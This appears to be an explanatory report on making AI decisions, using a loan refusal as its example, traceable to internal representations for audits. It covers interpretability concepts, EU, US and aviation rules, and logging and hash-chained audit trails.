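# Tracing AI Decisions to Explicit Internal Representations as an Audit Requirement

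## What it means for a decision to be traceable

A computer system's decision is traceable when somebody can follow it back, step by step, to the inputs and the rules that turned them into an answer. For most software this is laborious but possible, because a programmer wrote the rules. It is much harder for modern AI systems, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that were set by training, not chosen by a person. One response is to require traceability to pass an audit. For each output, the operator would have to supply a *trace*, which is an account linking the output to the inputs, representations and constraints that produced it. A *representation* is an internal state of the system that stands for something, such as an applicant's debts, and a *constraint* is a written rule that the output must satisfy. An outside auditor would then check the account against the system itself.

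### A loan decision that anyone can trace

Credit scorecards make decisions traceable almost by accident. A scorecard is a table that assigns points to facts about a loan applicant. The lender adds up the points and approves the loan if the total reaches a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 620 and an applicant has six years in the same job, two late payments on file, and a debt ratio (the share of income that goes on repaying debts) of 45%.

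| Item | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 600 | 600 |
| Income | +50 | 650 |
| Six years of employment | +25 | 675 |
| Debt ratio of 45% | −40 | 635 |
| Two late payments | −30 | 605 |

The total is 15 points short, so the lender refuses the loan. The reasons are in the table, which shows a 40-point penalty for the debt ratio and a 30-point penalty for late payments. It also shows that the score would be 645 without the debt penalty and 635 without the late-payment penalty. Either score clears the cutoff, so the lender refuses the loan only because both penalties apply, and the applicant would need to fix only one of them.

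Calling the two negative rows "the reasons" means comparing every row with zero. If the card offered up to 60 points for long employment, the applicant also fell 35 points short of the maximum there, and those 35 points would have been enough to change the decision as well. A lender has to decide which comparison to report, and can do so openly because the full table settles the facts under either one.

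Suppose the lender must never use an applicant's postcode. An auditor can check this by confirming that the table has no postcode row. The auditor can also change the postcode on the application, redo the sum and get 605 again. Because the table is the whole computation, the missing row proves that the postcode is not used. This proof is fairly narrow, though, because income differs between neighbourhoods. The income row therefore carries some information about where the applicant lives, which the constraint as written does not forbid.

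### The same application in a language model

Suppose the lender instead pastes the application into a language model, with an instruction to answer "approve" or "refuse". The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists go through a series of *layers*, each of which combines the numbers it receives, using weights fixed during training, and passes new numbers to the next layer. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its *activations*.

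After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. If "refuse" has a logit of 2.1 and "approve" has 0.7 (invented figures), then "refuse" is e^(2.1 − 0.7), or about four, times as likely, and the model answers "refuse".

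Someone who holds the weights can save every activation and repeat every multiplication, much as the lender can redo the sum. But the activations have no labels like those in the left-hand column of the table. The −40 in the scorecard is labeled "debt ratio" because a person designed that row. In the model, information about the debt ratio is spread across many activations, and a single activation usually helps represent several unrelated things, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

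So the auditor cannot read the reasons directly from the model, and there is no explicit debt penalty to remove. The postcode constraint is the hardest to check. The postcode may appear in the text of the application, and if the lender deletes it, the name of an employer or a bank branch may still reveal it. Changing the postcode and running the model again still helps. A different answer would show that the model broke the rule, but the same answer would show only that the postcode did not decide this application. It might still decide one closer to the approval threshold.

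The law often obliges lenders to give reasons for a refusal, so the lender might also ask the model for them. The model would probably produce a sensible sentence about a high debt ratio, but that sentence would come out of the same unlabelled computation as the refusal, so it would need tracing too.

Researchers who study the inside of these models have partial substitutes for the missing column. A *feature* is a direction in the activations, meaning a particular pattern of proportions among the numbers, that stands for something a person can name. If a model has a feature for heavy debt, the strength of that pattern on this application is the closest equivalent to a row in the scorecard. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to test whether the output changes as the trace predicts. Suppressing the heavy-debt feature and checking how the logits change is the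 equivalent of crossing out the −40.

### When a representation is explicit

The audit requirement depends on what counts as an *explicit* representation. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1990) argues that explicitness is a matter of degree and depends on the user. The less computation a user needs to extract a piece of information from a state, the more explicitly the state encodes it for that user. The numeral "5" encodes the number five about as explicitly as anything can. "The fifth root of 3125" encodes it less explicitly, and "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" less explicitly still. All three are written down, so this definition differs from the common-sense one, which counts anything written down as explicit. Kirsh was writing while researchers were arguing over whether human minds hold rules and beliefs explicitly, as the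 symbols in a classical AI program do, or implicitly, in the connections of a network.

In its strict form, the test requires that the user can extract the information in constant time, meaning with a fixed amount of work however large the encoding is. One philosophical objection is that this rules out nearly every sentence of natural language. The objection seems right, because a reader has to parse a sentence, and longer sentences take longer. A bank's written lending policy would then not count as explicit, which would be a strange result for an audit rule. The graded version of the test works better. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also treats explicitness as a matter of degree, and takes a position between two views that Kirsh had labelled structural and process. The structural view is based on the form of the stored state, and the process view on how readily the system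 can access it.

The phrase "for a given user" matters most for auditing. Someone who has memorised the powers of five recalls the fifth root of 3125 instead of computing it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, makes a similar point with an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for someone who has the key and the means to use it.

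An explicit representation, in the sense an audit needs, has a stated meaning that a person can read directly, and the system uses it to compute the output. A representation can meet one of these conditions without the other. The next layer of a model can use some activation patterns with a single multiplication, even though a person who has studied them for a month still can't interpret them. Any auditor can read the log line "debt ratio: high", but if no later step of the computation takes it as input, it played no part in the decision.

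### What a model holds and what it uses

Baker and colleagues distinguish four properties that people run together when they call an internal state a representation: the state carries information about something, the information is useful for the task, it is in a usable format, and the system uses it. They use the retina to show that useful information may not be in a usable format. Its signals contain everything needed to identify an object, but they are so tangled that the brain must process them much further before it can do so.

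The usual test for a usable format is *linear decoding*. A researcher collects activations for many inputs, then fits a weighted sum of them that predicts the property. If a weighted sum recovers the debt ratio from the activations at some layer, a later layer could recover it just as easily, since weighted sums are most of what layers compute. The test applies Kirsh's measure with the user fixed in advance. Neuroscientists often use "explicit" in nearly this sense, for information that one further stage of processing can reach.

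Decoding information from a model's activations does not show that the model used it. An auditor checking the postcode constraint might fit a decoder that recovers the applicant's postcode area from the activations nine times out of ten, but that would be no evidence that the model used the postcode in refusing the loan. Baker and colleagues stress that a state can hold relevant information in an easily decodable form and still be causally inert. In one of their examples, a subject watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Parts of the nervous system may track the directions of single dots and small clusters, but perhaps only some of this potentially useful information affects the judgement.

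A decoder's failure to find the information is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a format the decoder cannot read. An auditor who relied on decoding alone could therefore accuse a lender who followed the rule and clear one who broke it.

Showing that a system uses an internal state to make a decision requires intervening on that state. Neuroscientists came to accept that one region of the monkey brain represents motion partly because interfering with it changed the animals' decisions. Baker and colleagues apply the same standard to language models. They count a state that correlates with a concept as a representation, in the demanding sense, only if changing it alters the output in a predictable way.

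Intervention can show that an internal state affects a decision without showing what the state represents. Researchers have known for decades that a structure in the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog to snap at prey, but they still dispute what its activity represents. An auditor who suppresses a pattern and sees a refusal become an approval faces the same problem. The pattern may represent the debt ratio, or it may represent money trouble in general and respond just as strongly to the word "overdraft". The auditor needs separate evidence for what the pattern represents.

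Philosophers of AI have turned these points into criteria. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts a pattern of activations h(x), computed for an input x, as representing a property Z if h(x) correlates with Z, the model uses that information to perform its task, and h(x) can misrepresent Z. The first two criteria also appear in a 2023 proposal by Harding, who tied them to a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) contains two objections to that proposal. The first is that criteria relative to a task support only the claim that a system represents something *for* that task, so they lose generality. The second is that misrepresentation should not be a criterion at all.

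The loss of generality may be a real drawback for a general theory of what models represent, but an auditor can accept it because the question is only about refusing loans. The concept of misrepresentation seems worth keeping for practical reasons, wherever it belongs in the theory. If the heavy-debt pattern activates at full strength for an applicant with a debt ratio of 20%, the model has misrepresented the applicant's debt, and an auditor needs a way to state that.

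### Traceability and its neighbours

Traceability overlaps in meaning with three other terms, and policy documents switch between them. Computer scientist Joshua Kroll gives the broadest account of traceability in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). In his account, it covers how a system worked, how people created it, and for what purpose. It connects records of the system's construction and mechanical operation to the goals of governance, so that people can understand why the system behaves as it does.

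Some official definitions of traceability cover how a system was built but not how it reached a particular decision. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, which advised the US Department of Defense in 2019, calls an AI system traceable when technical experts understand its technology, development processes and methods of operation, including its data sources and documentation. A lender could fully meet that standard and still be unable to explain any of its refusals. Guidance from PANELFIT, a European project on the ethics and law of data technologies, is closer to what an auditor would want because it also calls for documenting the system's decisions, so that someone can find out why a particular decision was wrong.

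*Explainability*, in the same guidance, means that people can understand and trace a decision, with explanations suited to the listener, whether a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. A good explanation for the refused applicant is short and leaves most things out, and an explanation can fully satisfy its audience and still be false. A trace has to pass a check, regardless of who finds it satisfying. *Interpretability* is research into what a model's internal states mean. It supplies candidates for the missing left-hand column, but its results usually concern how a model works across many inputs, so applying them to one loan is a further step.

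*Auditability* is the most independent of the four. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as the capacity of a system and the processes around it to be evaluated systematically and independently against standards fixed beforehand, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. The paper lists data traceability and access to logs among the things that make such evaluation possible, but an audit can succeed with no trace at all. One of the paper's examples is ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The journalists compared its scores with what the defendants later did, and reported bias against Black defendants without seeing inside the program. An auditor could study a lender's refusal rates by neighbourhood in the same way.

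Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that policy should make public the assumptions and choices behind a computer system, and the grounds on which its owners judged it good enough to use, rather than seek an explanation for each of its behaviours. This is a serious alternative to tracing single outputs, because it puts the burden on the people who chose to deploy the system and does not depend on a breakthrough in reading neural networks. It works best for complaints about a system as a whole. The applicant with 605 points is complaining about one refusal, and she could not learn from a published list of design assumptions whether the late payments or the postcode caused it.

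### Six conditions for a full trace

Together, these works suggest six conditions that a full trace of one output has to meet. No single work sets out all six. The selection and arrangement are this report's own, and two of the conditions go further than their sources.

1. The operator records the run. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an AI agent that reads files, keeps a memory and calls other software, treats traceability as the ability to reconstruct how an output came about, including the inputs, intermediate decisions, memory use and tool calls. Kroll's records of mechanical operation belong here too. For the loan, the *audit trail* (the stored, tamper-evident record from which someone can rebuild the trace later) would hold the exact text of the application, the instructions to the model, the result of any credit check and the identity of the model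 version. That last item is easy to lose. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, describes a software pipeline that approved a release on the strength of fourteen evidence records, every one of which had an empty identity field. The records existed, and they could not establish which system they described.

2. A person can read the representation. This comes from Kirsh's measure of explicitness, with the auditor as the user, and from the account of usable formats in Baker and colleagues. "Debt ratio above 40%" passes. A list of four thousand activations fails, however accurate it is.

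3. The model uses the representation. The sources are the use criterion in Harding's proposal and the distinction that Baker and colleagues draw between decodable and causally effective states. If the trace blames the debt ratio, weakening that state should move the answer towards "approve", and by roughly the amount that the trace implies. Researchers call the general property *faithfulness*: the degree to which a trace describes the computation that took place, and not merely a plausible one.

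4. The auditor knows how complete the trace is. Verma and colleagues write of audits that are "complete and reliable", which is the nearest any of these works comes, and asking for a measured degree is stricter. Suppose the trace attributes 1.0 of the 1.4-point gap between the two logits to the debt ratio and the late payments. By that measure it is about 71% complete. The figure can flatter, because the unexplained 0.4 might be one large push towards refusal and an almost equal push against it, and either could involve the postcode. A scorecard has no remainder of this kind.

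5. The trace links the output to the constraints that applied. Azarang quotes an international software standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, in which traceability is a matter of how far somebody can show that separate items are related, with requirements and verifications among the examples. Azarang also adds a level above traceability, *justifiability*, which asks whether the evidence available at the time licensed the step, and which alone can return the answer "no". Azarang's subject is the release of software. Applying the idea to a single output is the other place where the condition outruns its source. For the loan it means a record that somebody checked this refusal against the postcode rule, by a stated method, with a result that could have blocked it.

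6. A second auditor gets the same trace. Independence is part of what Verma and colleagues mean by an audit, and they note that outsiders do not find a company's internal audits credible. Agreement between independent auditors is a harder matter. Azarang graded 30 public software repositories twice against a printed five-level scale, the second time without sight of the first grades, and the two passes agreed on 23 of 30 cells in one comparison and 19 of 30 in the other. Those were judgements about published records, with written definitions to hand. Two auditors putting names to patterns inside a neural network have much more room to differ.

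A lender using the scorecard can meet all six conditions by filing a sheet of paper. With the language model, meeting one condition does little to meet the others. A lender could store every activation behind the refusal and still have nothing that a person can read. A person can read the model's own sentence about the debt ratio, but can't tell from it whether the debt ratio had anything to do with the refusal.

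## What the law and engineering standards already require

A lender that refuses an applicant must already follow rules about that individual refusal. Some require a record, such as a stored copy of the application and the answer. Others require a stated reason that the applicant or a loan officer can understand and act on. A full trace would also need an account of the internal computation, which a language model does not produce on its own. Current law often requires records and reasons but almost never an account of the computation, though a few provisions come close.

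### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it. If a bank buys a credit-scoring product, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

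| Provision | Who must act | What it requires | Kind of requirement | Applies to credit systems from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 12 and 19 | Provider | Automatic logs of events, kept for at least six months | Record | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | Provider | Output that the deployer can interpret, with instructions for use | Reason, in general terms | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | Provider | A design that lets a human overseer interpret, override or stop the system | Reason, for the overseer | 2 December 2027 |
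| Annex IV | Provider | Documentation of the system's general logic and design choices | Account of the system as a whole | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Deployer | An explanation to the person affected | Reason, for the applicant | 2 August 2026, on its wording |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk chapter, partly because the technical standards for providers were late. Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027. AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12 to 14, Article 86 or Annex IV.

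Many systems will be exempt even after the later date. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system already on the market on the date of application only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards. A bank that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could remain exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

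Article 86, the right to an explanation, sits outside the postponed chapter, so it falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 (*Article 113*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Article 111 also seems to exclude every system in service today. Together, these provisions suggest that the right is formally in force but applies to almost nobody yet.

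#### What the logs have to contain

Article 12 is the only one of these provisions that mentions traceability by name. The European Commission's *Article 12* page says that high-risk systems must allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The level of traceability has to suit the system's purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the logs must capture events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, and events that help the provider and deployer monitor the system in use. The stated purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affected.

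The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit systems, so the provider decides which events are relevant. Article 12 does not expressly require the provider to store the text of an application or the version of the model that answered it, though a lender would need both, among other things, to reconstruct the refusal. Choosing what to log and making a stored run repeatable are also engineering problems.

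Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer depending on the system's purpose. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Six months is short for tracing decisions, because an applicant who learns a year after being refused that her neighbours were also refused may find that the only evidence of how the system ran is gone.

#### Interpreting an output

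Articles 13 and 14 concern the people who use the system. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Because of that qualifier, a provider whose system has no such capabilities has nothing to describe there, although the general duty of transparency remains.

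Article 14 requires that the people assigned to oversee the system can correctly interpret its output, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available", so the duty may grow as tools improve. But the article doesn't specify a particular tool, and interpreting an output can require much less than tracing how the model produced it. In the loan example, the model gives "refuse" about four times the probability of "approve". A manual could tell the loan officer what share of past applicants with that ratio defaulted. She could then interpret the output correctly and decide whether to override it without knowing why the model favored refusing this applicant.

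#### General logic

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain, and it comes closer to covering the system's internal workings than any other part of the Act that applies to a lender. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the provider must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main classification choices, what the system is designed to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters".

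That last phrase can be read in two ways. In machine learning, parameters are the weights learned in training. In ordinary use, they are the factors a decision depends on, such as income or debt. The difference hardly matters for the scorecard, because the 40-point penalty is both the weight and the factor's relevance. It matters a lot for a language model, because a regulator would learn nothing from a list of billions of weights, and no one could state the relevance of any single weight. A provider would more plausibly vary the debt ratio across many applications and report the average effect, which is useful information but describes the model's behaviour from outside.

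On either reading, the provider writes the document before the system goes on the market and keeps it available to national authorities for ten years. The same document covers every applicant, and Annex IV gives applicants no right to see it. Smaller companies may supply the same elements in a simplified form. Researchers have tried to connect findings about a model's internal circuits to the statements that Annex IV requires, but the annex does not oblige anyone to do so.

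A lender that builds its own system on a general-purpose chatbot takes on all of this itself, because a company that adapts a general AI system for a high-risk use becomes its provider under Article 25. The lender would then need information that only the chatbot's maker has. The amended article obliges the maker to cooperate, including by handing over documentation, describing known failure modes and giving targeted technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Even then, another paragraph requires suppliers of components and models to agree in writing what information and access they will provide. It is unclear how much that would help a small lender dealing with a large supplier, and the Act does not list model internals among the things to be handed over.

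### The explanation owed to the applicant

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must explain what part the AI system played in the decision and what the decision was mainly based on. A recital quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* page refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so the right can cover a loan refusal that an officer signs after reading that output.

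A bank could probably meet the first requirement by stating that a model produced a recommendation and an officer followed it. The second requirement, "the main elements of the decision", demands more, but those elements could be the ones the officer relied on, even if the model's recommendation rested on others. Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law gives the same right, as one does for fully automated decisions.

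Since 2018, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has entitled people subject to solely automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

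A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. She asked the agency how it had reached that result. The Austrian authorities found its answer inadequate, and the dispute over enforcement reached the Court.

The Court held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* in using her personal data to reach the specific result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result.

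For the scorecard, that means stating that removing either penalty would have lifted her over the cutoff. For the language model, the lender could change the debt ratio from 45% to 30%, run the application again and report whether the answer changed. This would give the applicant true and useful information without anyone having to inspect an activation. It would not show whether the model used the postcode, because her address could also have pushed the model towards refusal even if a lower debt ratio would have changed the result.

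Because the judgment uses the word "actually", a fluent explanation that the model wrote about itself would not meet the standard if the model had reached its answer some other way. The Court therefore requires something like faithfulness, but it does not set out how to establish it for a neural network. It also reasonably rejected the full list of steps as a way of informing the customer, since she could do nothing with it, though an auditor might want that list.

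The judgment does leave room for such an auditor. Dun & Bradstreet argued that an explanation would expose its trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the customer may see. A national law cannot rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. In a disputed case, a regulator could therefore see the algorithm behind one person's score, but whether it could learn anything from the algorithm would depend on the algorithm's design.

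### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse an application to either state their reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal ones. A letter that cites only the lender's internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score is insufficient.

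Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must also relate to and accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the letter has to include it, even if it seems odd to her. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, according to the commentary.

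As the scorecard showed, the reasons for a decision depend on what the applicant is compared with. The commentary addresses this without requiring any one method. One accepted method is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cutoff, and to report the factors where she fell furthest below it. Suppose those averages were 30 points for income, 45 for employment, −35 for debt and −15 for late payments (invented figures that add up to 625 with the base of 600).

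| Factor | Applicant | Average near the cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +50 | +30 | +20 |
| Employment | +25 | +45 | −20 |
| Debt ratio | −40 | −35 | −5 |
| Late payments | −30 | −15 | −15 |

By this method, the first reason on the letter is length of employment, even though it earned the applicant 25 points. The debt ratio comes last because people who narrowly pass also tend to carry heavy debts. The letter would be lawful, and anyone with the scorecard and the averages could reproduce it. But comparing the applicant with zero instead of the averages would give different reasons from the same computation, so an audit rule for traces would have to specify the comparison or require the operator to declare it.

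Applying the rule to a language model is harder because the model has no column of points to compare. In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if the lender then cannot give specific and accurate reasons. The circular also warned that a lender using tools that explain a model after the fact must be able to validate how closely the tools' approximations match the model. Circular 2023-03 added that lenders cannot just pick the closest item from the sample checklist in Regulation B if it does not describe the real reason.

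These circulars are guidance on how the Bureau reads the law, and the Bureau can withdraw them without Congress. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice, so anyone citing either circular as current needs to check that notice and whatever the Bureau has issued since. The lender's duty to give reasons does not depend on the circulars. The statute requires specific reasons, and the regulation and its commentary require that these be the principal reasons and describe factors the lender actually used, whatever technology produced the refusal.

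Regulation B also has a record-keeping rule that is stronger for this purpose than the AI Act's. For consumer credit, lenders must generally keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. The rule does not require them to keep a record of how the decision was computed from that information.

### Model-risk rules for banks

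Bank supervisors focus on the risk to lenders, since a bad model can lose money across thousands of loans. Their approach comes from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. It called for people independent of a model's developers to challenge its assumptions, check that its design was conceptually sound, and compare its predictions with what happened. It also called for documentation detailed enough that someone unfamiliar with the model could understand how it operates and where it fails.

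Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has explicitly extended this approach to AI and machine learning models in Guideline E-23. From 1 May 2027, institutions will need to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, and apply controls from a model's design to its retirement.

A validator working under either document asks whether the model is sound enough for the bank to rely on. A model that performs well overall may pass even if it refuses slightly too many people in a few unusual situations. This doesn't directly help the applicant with 605 points. But validation gives banks staff whose job is to doubt models, which most other companies that use AI lack. These staff are the people at a lender most likely to check whether a stated reason is accurate.

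### Aircraft software

Engineers who write aircraft software define traceability more strictly than any of these lawyers do. Their standard is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. Aviation authorities accept it as a way to show that airborne software is fit for certification. The amount of evidence it requires depends on what a failure could do, from no effect on safety to the loss of the aircraft.

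For all but the least critical software, developers trace requirements in both directions. They link system requirements to software requirements, and link those to more detailed requirements, lines of source code, and tests with recorded results. The depth of the chain varies with criticality, and at the upper levels someone can follow the links from a line of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

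A lender could build the scorecard this way. One requirement would be to subtract 40 points when the debt ratio exceeds 40%. It would link to the lines of code that do the subtraction and to a test that checks that a ratio of 45% gives −40. Following the links backwards, from code to requirement, protects the applicant. If a programmer had added a line that read her postcode, it would link to no requirement, and a reviewer would have to remove it or find out why it was there. Testing alone might miss it, because the tests might not include the postcodes that mattered.

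To support these links, DO-178C requires developers to measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. If a rule refused a loan only when the applicant had both a high debt ratio and two late payments, a tester would have to show that changing either condition alone could change the decision. Researchers run similar interventions on neural networks, but in DO-178C software an engineer has written down each condition beforehand.

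The method fails when training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. Engineers can trace all of the program that multiplies activations by weights, because it is ordinary software. But the lending behaviour is in the weights, and nobody wrote a requirement for any of them. Training adjusts them together over many examples, so a single weight can be traced only to the whole training set. A reviewer looking for code that has no requirement would not find a postcode rule that the model learned by accident.

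The coverage measure fails too. A simple network performs the same multiplications for every loan application, so one test can achieve perfect code coverage while exploring almost none of the network's behaviour.

Aviation bodies have mostly responded by shifting the evidence away from individual lines of code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), proposes *learning assurance*. Developers would define the conditions the model is meant to operate in, derive data requirements from them, and check that the training and test data cover those conditions. They would then have to give evidence that the model generalises to new inputs, tolerates disturbances, and behaves the same on the aircraft's hardware as it did in development. Developers would trace requirements to data and to tests of the trained model, without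 the source code step in DO-178C.

EASA also asks for explainability and distinguishes between audiences. Pilots need information quickly and in a form that helps with their next action, while engineers and accident investigators can take longer and need to know how a result came about. The paper goes further than most of the law discussed here because it includes methods for explaining a single output. It is still guidance, and applicants can choose their methods. EASA began moving to formal rules in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07.

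In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) recommends starting with lower-risk uses to gain experience. It also distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in service. The distinction matters for tracing because an auditor can rerun a fixed model later and get evidence about the same weights. In the EU, Regulation 2026/1744 amended the basic aviation law so that future rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account.

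### Where the law reaches into the model

The AI Act's provisions on inspection are the most likely place to find a legal requirement to account for internal representations, and Annex VII comes closest to imposing one. Annex VII governs assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that certifies some high-risk systems before sale. The notified body can ask for access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters, if every other reasonable way of verifying conformity has failed. Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that the same provision applies when notified bodies assess AI in products under EU safety laws such as the one on medical devices.

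An assessor who got access to the weights under this rule could run the kind of experiments that a full trace depends on, but the provider does not have to supply representations that the assessor can read. The rule also does not cover credit systems, because their providers assess themselves. Biometrics is the only group of Annex III uses on the new list of categories for notified bodies.

The amended Act also lets the European Commission's AI Office appoint independent experts and order operators to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", which could include explanations of internal computation. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. They exclude systems provided by financial institutions and overseen by those institutions' own supervisors,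 so they would normally not cover a bank's loan model. The Office can choose whether to issue such an order, whereas an audit requirement would apply to every output automatically.

For ordinary credit decisions, the strongest pressure to examine a model's internals comes from the accuracy requirements for explanations, even though these don't refer to model internals. The Court of Justice requires lenders to explain the principles actually applied, and Regulation B's commentary requires them to disclose the factors actually considered. A lender can defend a stated reason by testing inputs alone, for example by changing the debt ratio and seeing whether the decision changes. But if an applicant's expert then showed that two applications differing only in postcode got different decisions, the lender's letter about debt would be incomplete at best, and the lender would need better evidence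 of what the model had used. Neither the judgment nor the commentary specifies what that evidence should be for a neural network.

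## Recording and replaying the run

Before anyone can argue about what a model used in refusing a loan, the lender and the applicant's expert have to agree on which model ran, on which text, and with which settings. Recording these details is the lowest layer of a trace, and it is mostly ordinary record-keeping. An auditor tests the record with a *replay*, feeding the stored input to the same model and checking that the same answer comes out.

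### What the log has to hold

A log is good enough for a replay if an outsider could use it to rebuild the run a year later without asking anyone at the lender. For the refused application, the log needs eight kinds of entry.

| Entry | In the loan example | What an auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The exact text of the application | The question itself, since even a reworded copy splits into different tokens |
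| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions to the model | Any way to tell a weak application from a strict instruction |
| Retrieved documents | The credit report and policy pages that software added to the input | What the model read, because the credit file may have changed since |
| Model version | A hash (a short fingerprint) of the weights | The model's identity, if the vendor updates a model and keeps its name |
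| Software and hardware | The serving program, its numerical libraries and the type of chip | An explanation for small numerical differences |
| Sampling settings and seed | The temperature and the starting number for the random draw | Whether the refusal was firm or a matter of luck |
| Tool calls | Each request to other software, with the reply | The origin of figures such as the debt ratio |
| Human approvals | Who cleared the model for lending, who signed this refusal, and why | Who had the authority to stop it |

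The sampling entry matters because sampling can change the decision. In the loan example, "refuse" is about four times as likely as "approve". Many systems draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so if no other token is plausible, about one run in five on this application would end in approval. The *temperature* divides the logits before the formula turns them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap between the two logits doubles from 1.4 to 2.8 and the chance of approval falls to about 6%. At zero, by convention, the program always takes the most likely token. The *seed* is the number that starts the random generator, and the same seed gives the same draws. Without these entries, nobody can tell whether the model would nearly always refuse this applicant or whether she was refused because of an unlucky draw.

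Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) work through a similar case at an imaginary bank in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. A customer follows a mortgage chatbot's guidance, and the bank's underwriters later judge the product unsuitable for that customer. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was answering, which prompt templates and settings were active, and who had approved them. At many companies, that information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Their design gathers it in one chronological ledger that records human decisions on equal terms with technical events. An approval, or a waiver of a normal control, gets an entry with its owner, rationale, scope and links to supporting documents.

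This ledger would be more useful for an investigation than for a replay. Ojewale and colleagues aim to keep enough to understand the context in which a system behaved as it did, but not "every low-level knob", and a replay needs some of those settings. Their small demonstration library also protects privacy by recording a hash of each request and response, with at most a short preview of the text. An auditor with a copy of the application can hash it and check it against the recorded hash. But nobody can recover the application from its hash, so the lender must keep the full text elsewhere, under stricter access controls.

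### Making the record hard to alter

A log in the lender's own database is only as trustworthy as the people who can write to it. A common protection is a *hash chain*. A hash function H turns any text into a short value of fixed length, and any change to the text almost certainly changes the value. In a chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

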